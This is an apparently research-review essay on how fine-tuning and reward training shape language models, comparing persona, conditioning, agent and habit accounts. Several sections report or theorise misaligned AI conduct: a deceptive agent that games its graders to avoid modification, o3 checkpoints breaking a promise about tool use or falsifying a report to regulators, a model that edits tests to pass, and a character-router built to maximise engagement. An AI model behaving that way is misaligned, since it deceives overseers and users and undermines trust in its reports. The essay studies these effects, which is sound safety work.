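Many developers think fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. For example, a base model has seen both good and bad code and can write either. It often writes bad code because bad code is common, and fine-tuning makes it write the good kind. The less a model learns in fine-tuning, the more its behaviour must depend on what it learned in pre-training, including its stock of characters. The evidence for this view is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment in which models struggled to learn encryption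 schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

They also argue that a character is a simple way to fit the training data. A base model can already represent many agents pursuing many goals, so it needs only small changes to represent one more. Nearly all fine-tuning for assistants is conversational, and developers reward answers that a knowledgeable and decent person might give. Deep learning also probably tends to adapt existing machinery instead of building new machinery. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

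Measurements inside models fit this argument. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits, extracted early in a model's pre-training, could still steer its behaviour after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning preserves much of the model's internal mechanisms for characters, but it doesn't show that those mechanisms account for everything the fine-tuned model does.

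Both arguments could weaken as developers do more fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger reinforcement learning runs would give models more chances to learn goal-directed behaviour that doesn't belong to any character. The same could happen if developers trained models for jobs unlike anything a person does, such as reading genomic data or directly controlling hundreds of factories at once. But training data now includes text about earlier chatbots, which gives later models a more detailed AI character to reuse.

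Fine-tuning grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona view predicted behaviour less well by the end of the year. This is only an impression, and it covers models that are now old. In its *persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they explain all of it or will remain a good guide. In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critic accepts that developers have had real success in selecting for characters, but calls it risky to make this the main plan for superintelligence.

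### A coin that lands the way the Assistant would like

If fine-tuning only changed the Assistant's character, the model should predict everyone else as it did before. Marks and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of replying to it. In the message, the user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. If the coin lands heads, the user will ask for the chance of rolling a seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the user will ask for a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops after the user flips the coin, just before the result.

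Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues then built 50 versions of the message from five tasks that Claude prefers and five that it dislikes. They assigned the preferred task to heads in half the versions and to tails in the other half. The fine-tuned model favoured the coin result that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

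In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 versions of the message. Base models again stayed close to even. In fine-tuned models, the bias generally grew with model size but varied a lot between families. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless outcome an average probability of about 54%, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it 83%.

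Nguyen argues against the obvious explanation, that fine-tuning taught the models something about users. A model could learn from users' words as context, even though standard training doesn't score them. But safety training includes many harmful requests for the model to refuse, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more of them to ask for harm, which would push the bias the other way.

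Two further results connect the bias to the Assistant. Within each of six models, the harmful tasks that the Assistant most disliked tended to produce the largest bias. In OLMo 3.1, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, the bias appeared when the model learned from ranked pairs of chat answers. A sister model that went through the same stages, but with pairs ranked for reasoning quality, never developed the bias.

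This is a real instance of the side effects Jermyn worried about. Developers rewarded the Assistant's answers, which also changed the models' predictions about a coin in someone else's hand. Few developers would have thought to test for this, just as few would test a cheerful model on stories about strangers.

Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the bias. The Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, including other speakers' lines. The model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or the language model itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, which would be a step towards agency outside any persona. Nguyen's results don't distinguish leakage from a change to the predictor itself. One test would be to train models to play several distinct characters and see whether the bias matches each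 character's preferences.

The experiment rules out the simple view that fine-tuning adjusts one character and leaves the underlying predictor neutral. It doesn't strictly refute the idea that fine-tuning is conditioning, because "this is a story in which coins favour the Assistant" is also a condition. But if developers can add a condition like that after each surprising result, the idea no longer helps them predict anything.

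Other evidence from outside the chat format is mixed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without conversation markers, the model treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file, as a base model would. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, whereas a pure predictor would have continued the list.

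Researchers have also found features that exist only in fine-tuned models. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to occur with a particular concept. In a study by Minder and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model. Many of the new features in such studies relate to things an assistant does, such as refusing requests or answering questions about its own emotions.

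The low percentage supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what was already there, but less strongly than it seems to. A single new feature could control when a model refuses, yet it would count the same as a feature for a type of bird. Features inherited from pre-training may also be easier for researchers to recognise, in which case the studies would undercount new ones.

### A false denial in which nobody lies

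Even if everything a model writes comes from some character, knowing the characters may not be enough. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has learned two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics.

The model could learn to do this by making Alice a liar who knows the results and pretends not to. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who doesn't know the results, whenever someone mentions the 2024 Olympics. In that case neither character is dishonest, since Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole still gives a false impression of what it knows.

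The two solutions earn the same reward but should generalise differently. By the rule for characters, a lying Alice would be more likely to deceive people about other subjects. A model that switches to Bob would stay honest on other subjects, but in a conversation about the Olympics it might also seem to have forgotten everything else since 2020. Developers who assumed that a false answer must come from a dishonest character would look for the wrong problem in the model that switches. They would need to know what makes it switch, which neither character's traits determine.

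### Lessons from stories about other people

The rule for characters also does not easily explain an experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which models learned from short stories about humans rather than about the models themselves. Half the stories had a helpful, polite character, and the other half had a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the two animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

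After this training, the researchers chatted with the Assistant as usual and at some point told it not to do something. It showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit. Models evidently represent the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways, which supports the persona view.

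But the rule doesn't predict this result. In most of the training examples, a user asked for a story and the model wrote one. An ordinary helpful assistant would do the same, so the training should have given no evidence about whether the Assistant itself talks about bees. It's also unlikely that pre-training contained a kind of person who talks about bees when told not to do something, whom fine-tuning could then select. *Story Imprinting* proposes instead that the models learned to link a behaviour to an internal state, roughly that of a helpful speaker who has just received such an instruction. The Assistant later entered a similar state, and the behaviour followed.

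Resemblance between characters therefore matters as much as evidence about them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a related amendment, in which a default persona underlies all the others a model can adopt. Changes to this shared persona should spread widely, while changes to a more distant one should stay local. They fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts and found that a trained habit tended to spread less when the prompt had put the model in a state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. On this account, developers need to know both which character their training examples suggest and how much it shares with the one users normally meet.

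## The views that reward training builds an agent or a set of habits

Reward training changes a network's weights in whatever way raises the score, even if the resulting computation no longer predicts text. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis assumes that the network still predicts text, but nothing in the training requires this.

On one rival view, reward training may produce an agent, a system that chooses its outputs based on what it expects them to cause. On another, training produces a large collection of habits, each triggered by a certain kind of context, with no common aim. If either view is right, asking what the condition means to the model is partly the wrong question, because a condition doesn't drive the model's behaviour.

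### How a predictor could become an agent

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could turn a predictor into an agent. Which is more likely depends on how much the order in which the model learns things affects the final network.

Suppose the order matters a lot. A base model already contains machinery for planning, because it predicts people, who plan. When developers begin to reward helpfulness, the model at first predicts what a very helpful agent would write. It predicts the agent's planning along with its moods, gaps in knowledge and turns of phrase, most of which don't increase the reward. Training can then remove everything except the helper's core optimisation process and connect that process directly to the output. For example, a model that predicts a helpful accountant might answer a question about an obscure tax rule with "I'd have to look that up", whereas the optimisation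 process alone would search for the answer that will get the highest rating. Scores hold steady or improve throughout, so developers can't tell from them that the model has stopped predicting anyone.

If the order matters little, training tends to end at the simplest solution that scores well. A conditioned predictor has to store a description of its condition, and for helpfulness this could be long, covering whom to help, with what, and when to refuse. An agent with a short goal of its own, such as gaining power, can store much less. During each task, it works out what the developers want and does it, because a poor score might lead them to change the agent. Both networks need a good model of the world, so the agent has to store little extra to know what scores well.

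As an invented example, suppose each extra bit of description halves a solution's initial probability, and that the condition takes 40 bits while the agent's goal takes 30. Training then starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the agent. If the lengths were swapped, the same odds would favour the predictor. Nobody has measured these lengths in a real network. Computation also matters, because an agent that has to rediscover what its developers want in every task uses computation that a stored description would save.

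Hubinger and colleagues think the argument is much weaker for pre-training. Once a network has a model of the world, "predict the next token" is a simple goal to specify, so a deceptive agent can't be much simpler than one that pursues this goal. "Satisfy human preferences" takes more to specify, because something must pick out which facts about the world count as preferences. Pre-training also puts little pressure on a network to learn about its own situation, and it doesn't directly reward plans whose benefits come later. Reward training can remove both protections.

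They propose ways to stop a deceptive agent from forming, because they have little confidence that one could be contained. Such an agent could gamble that nobody will check a particular answer, and a single unchecked answer might be enough for a catastrophe. They suggest making the data collection process for training as simple as possible, so that an honest predictor needs fewer bits to describe it. The same reasoning favours rewards that a short condition can satisfy, such as "a careful expert wrote this". They also suggest checking whether a model's predictions unfold consistently with what people know about the world, though they admit this test is fuzzy.

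The KL penalty should help somewhat on the first route. A network has to reproduce many details that a bare planner would drop to stay close to the starting model's distribution, which favors keeping the predictive machinery. But the penalty depends only on outputs, so it is no larger for an agent that imitates those details than for a predictor that produces them naturally.

### Shoggoths and routers

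An agent might also exist alongside the characters without replacing them. Marks and colleagues discuss this possibility using an internet drawing of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster, wearing a friendly mask. The monster is the language model and the mask is the Assistant. In this picture, the model has its own, possibly inscrutable, aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those aims. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a view of the model as like an operating system, which runs programs but has no aims of its own. On that view, the model only computes how the Assistant would probably behave, and any aims belong to the Assistant.

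The router, a mechanism that fine-tuning adds to choose which character appears, is a smaller departure from the operating system. In one example, the model picks whichever character keeps users engaged, so it might give one user a flatterer and another someone to argue with. Each character could be sincere, and none of them need care about engagement. A developer who studied the characters one at a time would therefore miss the aim. The same problem arises with the imaginary model that switched from Alice to Bob when someone mentioned the Olympics.

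A router need not be an agent in any strong sense. It may only have learned a habit of choosing the flatterer for lonely users. But if it predicts how long each character would keep a particular user talking and picks the one that would do so longest, it is a small planner. One could test which it is by changing the model's beliefs about what keeps people talking, since only a planner's choices would change in response.

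*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives a reason to think that reward training does more than select characters. If training only made a model more like Alice and less like Larry, the model's written reasoning should stay about as readable as theirs. But under enough reward pressure, the reasoning can become less readable and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. This is weak evidence that reward training builds an agent, because writing in a private shorthand is a skill, and the persona view already allows fine-tuning to teach new skills.

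### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, have used this kind of test to look for reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To tell a reward-seeker from a well-aligned model, the researchers lead the model to believe that its grader rewards something different from what its developers want.

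To create that belief, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented memos, news articles and transcripts that took it for granted, using about 4,600 documents for each belief they tested. The documents described what the grader or someone else preferred but never how AI models behave, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour from them. Writing the grader's preferences into the prompt would have been easier, but capable models may recognise a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

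Changing one belief at a time turned out not to work. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer. To prevent it, they taught each model about two authorities who wanted opposite things, and trained a second copy with the preferences swapped. If G is the grader, D the other authority and f a behaviour, the measure is

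Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − logit R(G wants not-f, D wants f),

where R is how often the model does f after learning the stated preferences, and logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method slightly favoured the grader for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had worked least well on this version.

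They then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. They used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of style and authorities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

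A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. To finish a coding task, the model needed a tool, but a supervisor would give it the necessary access only if it promised never to use that tool. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leaders who insist on honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints made the promise and then used the tool.

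| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before it learned from any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty therefore made almost no difference while the model believed the grader wanted completion, but it almost stopped breaking the promise when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. The results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

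Training that rewarded cheating also strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to pass by editing the tests. On one style choice in short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. In Kimi K2.5, another openly available model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The style choice, which involved loops and lists, has nothing to do with editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a particular cheat.

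All of the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary reward training comes from the one o3 run, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This is evidence against the idea that any such training produces reward-seekers, but not strong evidence against the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently and Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work.

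### A reward-seeking agent or a reward-seeking character

None of these experiments shows whether a network chooses its outputs to get a high score or predicts what a character who wanted a high score would write. Pre-training text contains many such characters, from students who care only about the exam to fictional machines that game their instructions. In one o3 transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model writes that "usually our responses are graded", makes the promise and decides to break it. Either an agent or a predictor playing the character of a calculating AI could have written that.

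The two views should predict different behavior in text where the Assistant is absent. Researchers could teach a model that its grader rewards strong chess moves, then have it continue the record of a game between two beginners. The beginners know nothing about the grader, so a predictor should still have them make beginners' mistakes, while an agent behind the characters would have a reason to improve their play. Better moves would not quite prove that such an agent exists, because the Assistant's preferences may carry over into other text, as they may have in the coin-flip experiment.

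Another test, though an expensive one, would be to train two base models, one of them without any text about AIs that chase rewards, and then give both the same reward training. If only the model that had seen such text became a reward-seeker, this would suggest that reward training had selected a character learned in pre-training. If both did, the result would be harder to interpret, because both models would still have seen text about people who try to please their examiners, and training could have selected that character instead.

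Measurements inside the network might be more direct. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, which found that steering the model away from its internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Researchers could also suppress the model's representation of the Assistant and test whether beliefs about the grader still affect what the model writes. If they do, the reward-seeking probably doesn't depend on the Assistant character.

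Whether reward training builds an agent matters because a new reward might replace a bad character but leave an agent's objective unchanged. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training would teach a reward-seeking model only what graders reward in which settings. They cite an earlier experiment in which such training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. This evidence is preliminary, and a reward-seeking character might respond in the same way.

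### Reward as a source of habits

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the idea that a model trained on reward should be expected to want it. In ordinary speech a reward is something people try to get. In reinforcement learning it is a number in the rule that changes the network. In a simple version of that rule, when a model has answered prompt s with text y, the change to its weights θ is

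Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y|s).

Here η is the step size, r the reward and b a typical reward for comparison. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes y more probable. If an answer earns more than the typical reward, the update makes it more probable and strengthens the computations that produced it. The network need not receive r as an input, represent it or have any attitude to it.

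Turner's example is a robot that gets a reward for picking up litter. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a version in which the robot learns a rule that amounts to "if there is trash near the centre of view, grab it". Each reward strengthens that rule. After long training, the robot may collect litter very reliably without ever representing a reward. Højmark and colleagues mention a partly similar real case, in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

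On Turner's account, a model can still come to value reward, but only if thoughts about the grader occur during training and lead to better-than-usual results, because training can't strengthen a computation that never happens. A system that already cares about something else may also have reason to avoid a reward that would change its aims, much as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to end up living for it.

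On this view, Jermyn's sentiment reward gives the model a set of tendencies, such as having a character smile when a scene turns tense, and there may be no fact about whether the model takes itself to describe a kinder world or a censored one. Turner would ask instead which inner values a given schedule of rewards produces. The order of training matters as well as what gets a high score, because early habits affect what a model tries later. For example, a model that has learned to repair faulty code will seldom try editing the tests, so later training has few chances to reinforce that cheat.

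Jermyn's worry still applies if training builds a set of habits, because the combined effect of a thousand habits in a new situation is as hard for a developer to foresee as the meaning of a condition. Betley hopes that better vocabulary will help, and proposes describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what a model does and may become active only in certain contexts. Betley takes the term from Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, in which a pattern's influence depends on how different the model's actions would be without it. Training strengthens or weakens these patterns, so this vocabulary is closer to the update rule than talk of characters or conditions, but we don't yet know whether it leads to better predictions.

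### Why one general strategy might beat many habits

The main reply to Turner is that training tends to favour compact, general solutions. Experiments on narrow training also bear on this tendency. A model trained on thousands of kinds of task could learn thousands of separate habits, or it could learn the single strategy of working out what each task's grader checks and supplying it. Practice on any task strengthens the shared strategy, while each habit improves only with practice on its own kind of task.

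A strategy that is reinforced on every kind of task can overtake habits that are each reinforced on only one, even if it starts out much rarer. Suppose training lasts 2,000 rounds, divided equally among the kinds of task, and each round multiplies the weights of the relevant habit and the shared strategy by 1.01. The strategy begins with a millionth of the weight of each habit. With only one kind of task, that ratio never changes. With two kinds, each habit gets 1,000 rounds and the strategy gets all 2,000, so each habit ends with only about 48 times the strategy's weight. With ten kinds, the strategy ends with about 60 times the weight of each habit. Real training would be slower to promote such a rare strategy, because it reinforces only what the model actually tries.

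*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in its own toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They report that the framework holds up across several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

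A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking, and so does reading instructions carefully. More varied training should strengthen these as well as reward-seeking, so variety alone can't explain why a model would learn to please the grader rather than do the task honestly. Flawed graders can push a model towards pleasing them, and more varied training may well include more of these, because every new environment needs a grader.

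The o3 results are hard to explain with simple habits alone. If the late checkpoint had broken promises out of a fixed habit, the rate would not have fallen from 87% to 9% because of a new belief about the grader, so the checkpoint must have used that belief. But using such beliefs could itself be a habit, which reward strengthened in coding tasks because it worked there. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. The same model might reason about graders when it writes code and about the user's satisfaction when it chats.

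The two views then disagree mainly about how many situations trigger this way of thinking. The results of the o3 run varied even within programming. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose markedly on short Python tasks and in the task with the broken promise, but the increase was smaller and less certain on a set of standard programming exercises. The model may have been less inclined to seek reward in those exercises, or it may have recalled the invented documents less often.

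## Does real training follow the Bayesian formula?

Korbak and colleagues' theorem describes the model that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. Real training runs usually stop before reaching that model, and some use a very weak penalty or none. Even a run that reached it would not by itself cause the large change in beliefs about the world that worried Jermyn, because the formula changes the relative probabilities of texts, and these can change without such a change in beliefs.

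### Texts and worlds

In the three-worlds example, the model starts out 98% sure that the world is ordinary. Suppose the reward is 1 for a positive text and 0 for any other, and β is close to zero. The optimum then keeps the positive texts and drops the rest. A text drawn from those that remain describes the ordinary world about 96% of the time, because a positive text is only 1.8 times as probable in the other two worlds. The chance that the strangers help each other rises only from 0.306 to 0.310. A stronger reward would make no difference, because all positive texts get the same reward.

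The much lower figure of 12% came from treating ten positive texts as ten reports from a single shared world, so that ten weak pieces of evidence multiplied into a strong one. The theorem does not justify this, because under the formula each text is a fresh draw and may describe a different world from the last.

The formula can produce a large shift. If one text consists of ten passages and all ten have to be positive, the probability of the ordinary world falls to 12%. A reward that only ecstatic texts satisfy could have a similar effect. If one text in a thousand is ecstatic in the ordinary world, compared with one in five in the other two, conditioning on ecstatic text lowers the probability of the ordinary world to about 20%. For an ordinary sentiment reward on short passages, though, a large shift has to come from how the network generalises.

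Networks may well pool evidence in this way. A network pre-trained on many documents that contain the same fact learns to use that fact everywhere, and fine-tuning adjusts the same weights. But this is a conjecture about networks, and the theorem does not support it. People who call fine-tuning "Bayesian" may mean either the theorem or the conjecture, and Jermyn's story about the strangers depends on the conjecture.

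### The same evidence counted many times

In an online discussion of conditioning, one reader suggested that developers use much weaker KL penalties than a Bayesian update would require. If so, real training might resemble a Bayesian update on a dataset with 50 copies of each example.

In the formula, this means dividing β by 50, which raises every likelihood factor to the fiftieth power. Suppose readers find one text inoffensive with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.90. A single update multiplies the odds of the first text over the second by 1.1, and fifty copies of that update multiply them by 117. The fifty copies contain no more evidence than one, so they don't justify the larger factor.

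The suggestion seems broadly right to me, but the number of copies is well defined only when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, in which case β = 1 means counting the evidence once. Most rewards have no natural scale, so we can't say how much evidence a given β represents.

Ordinary training algorithms also don't track which evidence they have already counted, so they reinforce a high-scoring answer again each time the model writes it. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) tried a variant in which a fixed reward moves the model a fixed amount from its starting point, as a piece of evidence should (*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*). Their model did not settle on a single answer, but it was unclear whether the method converges.

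### How far a run gets

The theorem doesn't specify how fast training approaches the optimum or describe the models along the way. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

The formula does produce this relation in a simple case. If the rewards of the starting model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the optimum for a given β has an average reward σ²/β higher and a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so

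gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL).

As β shrinks, the optima therefore follow the same kind of curve as the one observed. A half-finished run hasn't reached the optimum for its own β, but it might resemble the optimum for a larger one. We can't establish this from the curve's shape alone, because a less efficient run could follow the same kind of curve with a smaller slope.

In an older and sharper test, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes, scores from the small reward models kept rising, while scores from the large one peaked and then fell. At the same divergence from the starting model, runs with a KL penalty got higher scores from the small reward models than runs without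 one, but no better scores from the large one.

The formula describes the model with the highest average reward at a given divergence. The runs without a penalty earned less reward than the penalised runs at the same divergence, so they can't have matched the formula for any β. Stopping early also limits how far a model moves, but it doesn't lead to the same model as a penalty. Many algorithms limit how far the model can move in a single update. This controls the speed of training, but enough small updates can still take the model a long way.

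Today's penalties can be very weak. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the open-source training code open-instruct now fixes β at 0.05 instead of adjusting it during training as Ziegler and colleagues did. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, that value multiplies the odds of each correct answer by about 485 million, which for most questions is practically the same as conditioning strictly on the answer being correct.

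### Training with no penalty

Conditioning may persist even when developers drop the KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used a reward for success, with no KL penalty, to train copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They compared these with copies fine-tuned on example answers. At the same level of skill on the new task, the reward-trained models kept much more of their ability on unrelated tests.

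Shenfeld and colleagues trace this to where the training text comes from. A model trained on a reward learns from its own answers, so each update shifts probability among answers it already tends to write. Training on example answers can move it towards text it would almost never have produced. On the chemistry questions, models trained on their own answers stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not the training method also penalised wrong answers.

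They also prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the model closest to the starting model among all those that always pass. If the network can represent any distribution, that model is the starting model conditioned on passing.

Reinforcement learning on large models takes too much compute to run easily to convergence, so Shenfeld and colleagues checked the idea on a small image classifier. It had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They could calculate the closest passing distribution exactly, and a classifier trained directly on it forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Since forgetting closely followed the divergence in these tests, reinforcement learning probably ended near the exact conditional but not at it.

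### Why trained models repeat themselves

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a different conclusion about training without a penalty. Mode collapse means that a model with many good answers available keeps giving the same one. They analyse a simplified learner that has one adjustable number for each possible text and follows the gradient of the average reward exactly. For two texts i and j,

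d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ,

where p is a text's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average.

With the three toy texts, if the complaint earns 0 and the report and the note each earn 1, both good texts start with a = 0.6. The equation multiplies this by 0.3 for the report and by 0.1 for the note, so the report becomes increasingly likely relative to the note. Conditioning would keep the report 3 times as likely as the note, but under the equation the ratio rises to 24 by the time the complaint has fallen from 60% of the output to 1%, and to 74 when the complaint reaches 0.1%.

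The two results conflict because they simplify the training update differently. In Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, each round reweights the whole distribution and fits the model to the result, which raises the probability of every passing text by the same factor. In Sinha and colleagues' learner, how strongly an update pushes a text depends on how often the model already writes it. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real network, because the same weights determine the probability of every text.

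In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave every correctly formatted answer the same reward. The formula implies that the odds between 1 and 2 should stay the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. But across a range of penalties, in all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers.

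Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, so at least one must have settled on 2. No value of β makes 2 the more likely answer at the optimum, so any run that settled on 2 ended far from the optimum. The runs that settled on 1 could be close to the optimum if the starting model favoured 1 strongly enough.

GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the optimum itself is often collapsed. If two texts start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-reward text becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every answer a probability above zero, but its conclusion that this rules out collapse doesn't hold in practice, because nobody will ever see an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

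Repetition alone is therefore poor evidence against the formula. It counts against the formula when the model stops giving other answers that scored just as well as the one it repeats.

Both teams propose remedies that move training further from conditioning. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of the rarer good answers until all good answers are equally likely. Either method would give the report and the note half the probability each, discarding the starting model's three-to-one ratio in favor of the report. Developers who want variety may have to give up some of the base model's information about which good answers are plausible.

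### Extreme rewards and rare answers

A reward has a heavy tail when extremely high scores are rare but still frequent enough to dominate an average. A learned reward might have a heavy tail if the reward model occasionally makes huge mistakes.

Suppose the starting model writes a garbled text once in a billion samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000 while good texts score 1 or 2. At β = 1, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the garbled text. Even a model that wrote it in only 1% of its answers would raise its average reward by 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.15 from the starting model. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure, and the divergence in the book experiment was much larger, at about 10.

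Training would probably never sample a text this rare, as with the factorisation of a large number, so it would avoid the disaster the formula predicts. This protection is weaker if many texts share the same mistake or the training run is much longer. A bounded reward protects more reliably because it caps every likelihood factor.

Rare answers also complicate the debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only draws out old ones. The formula can't raise a probability of zero, but language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero. A base model that finds a correct proof once in ten billion attempts practically lacks the ability. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal model at β = 0.05 would find a correct proof in nearly 5% of attempts, and at β = 0.02 almost every time. Whether training reaches either optimum depends on whether the model finds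 easier successes along the way. So training can produce a skill that nobody could get from the base model and still be consistent with the conditioning view.

### When the model writes only part of the text

The theorem assumes that the model writes the whole text. A reader of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, asked what happens when a model queries a search engine or talks to a person during training. The model then writes only part of the text, and the optimum also depends on the search results or the person's replies.

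The difference can reverse a model's choices. Suppose an agent can choose a safe method that always earns 0.6 or a gamble that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the starting model picks each equally often. With β = 0.05, reweighting complete transcripts by their rewards would favour the gamble by a factor of about 1,500, because the highest-scoring transcripts are those in which the gamble succeeded. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty compares average rewards, 0.6 against 0.5, and favours the safe method by a factor of about 7.

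Conditioning a predictor on success in effect assumes that chance events will turn out well, but a trained agent can't control chance. So for agents that run programs and use websites, "the base model conditioned on success" doesn't correctly describe even the theoretical optimum, unless the agent's environment is fully predictable.

### The model that wrote about weddings

One reported case involves almost exactly Jermyn's reward. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) relates an anecdote from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI, when his team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's story would end up at a wedding party. The transition was usually smooth, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

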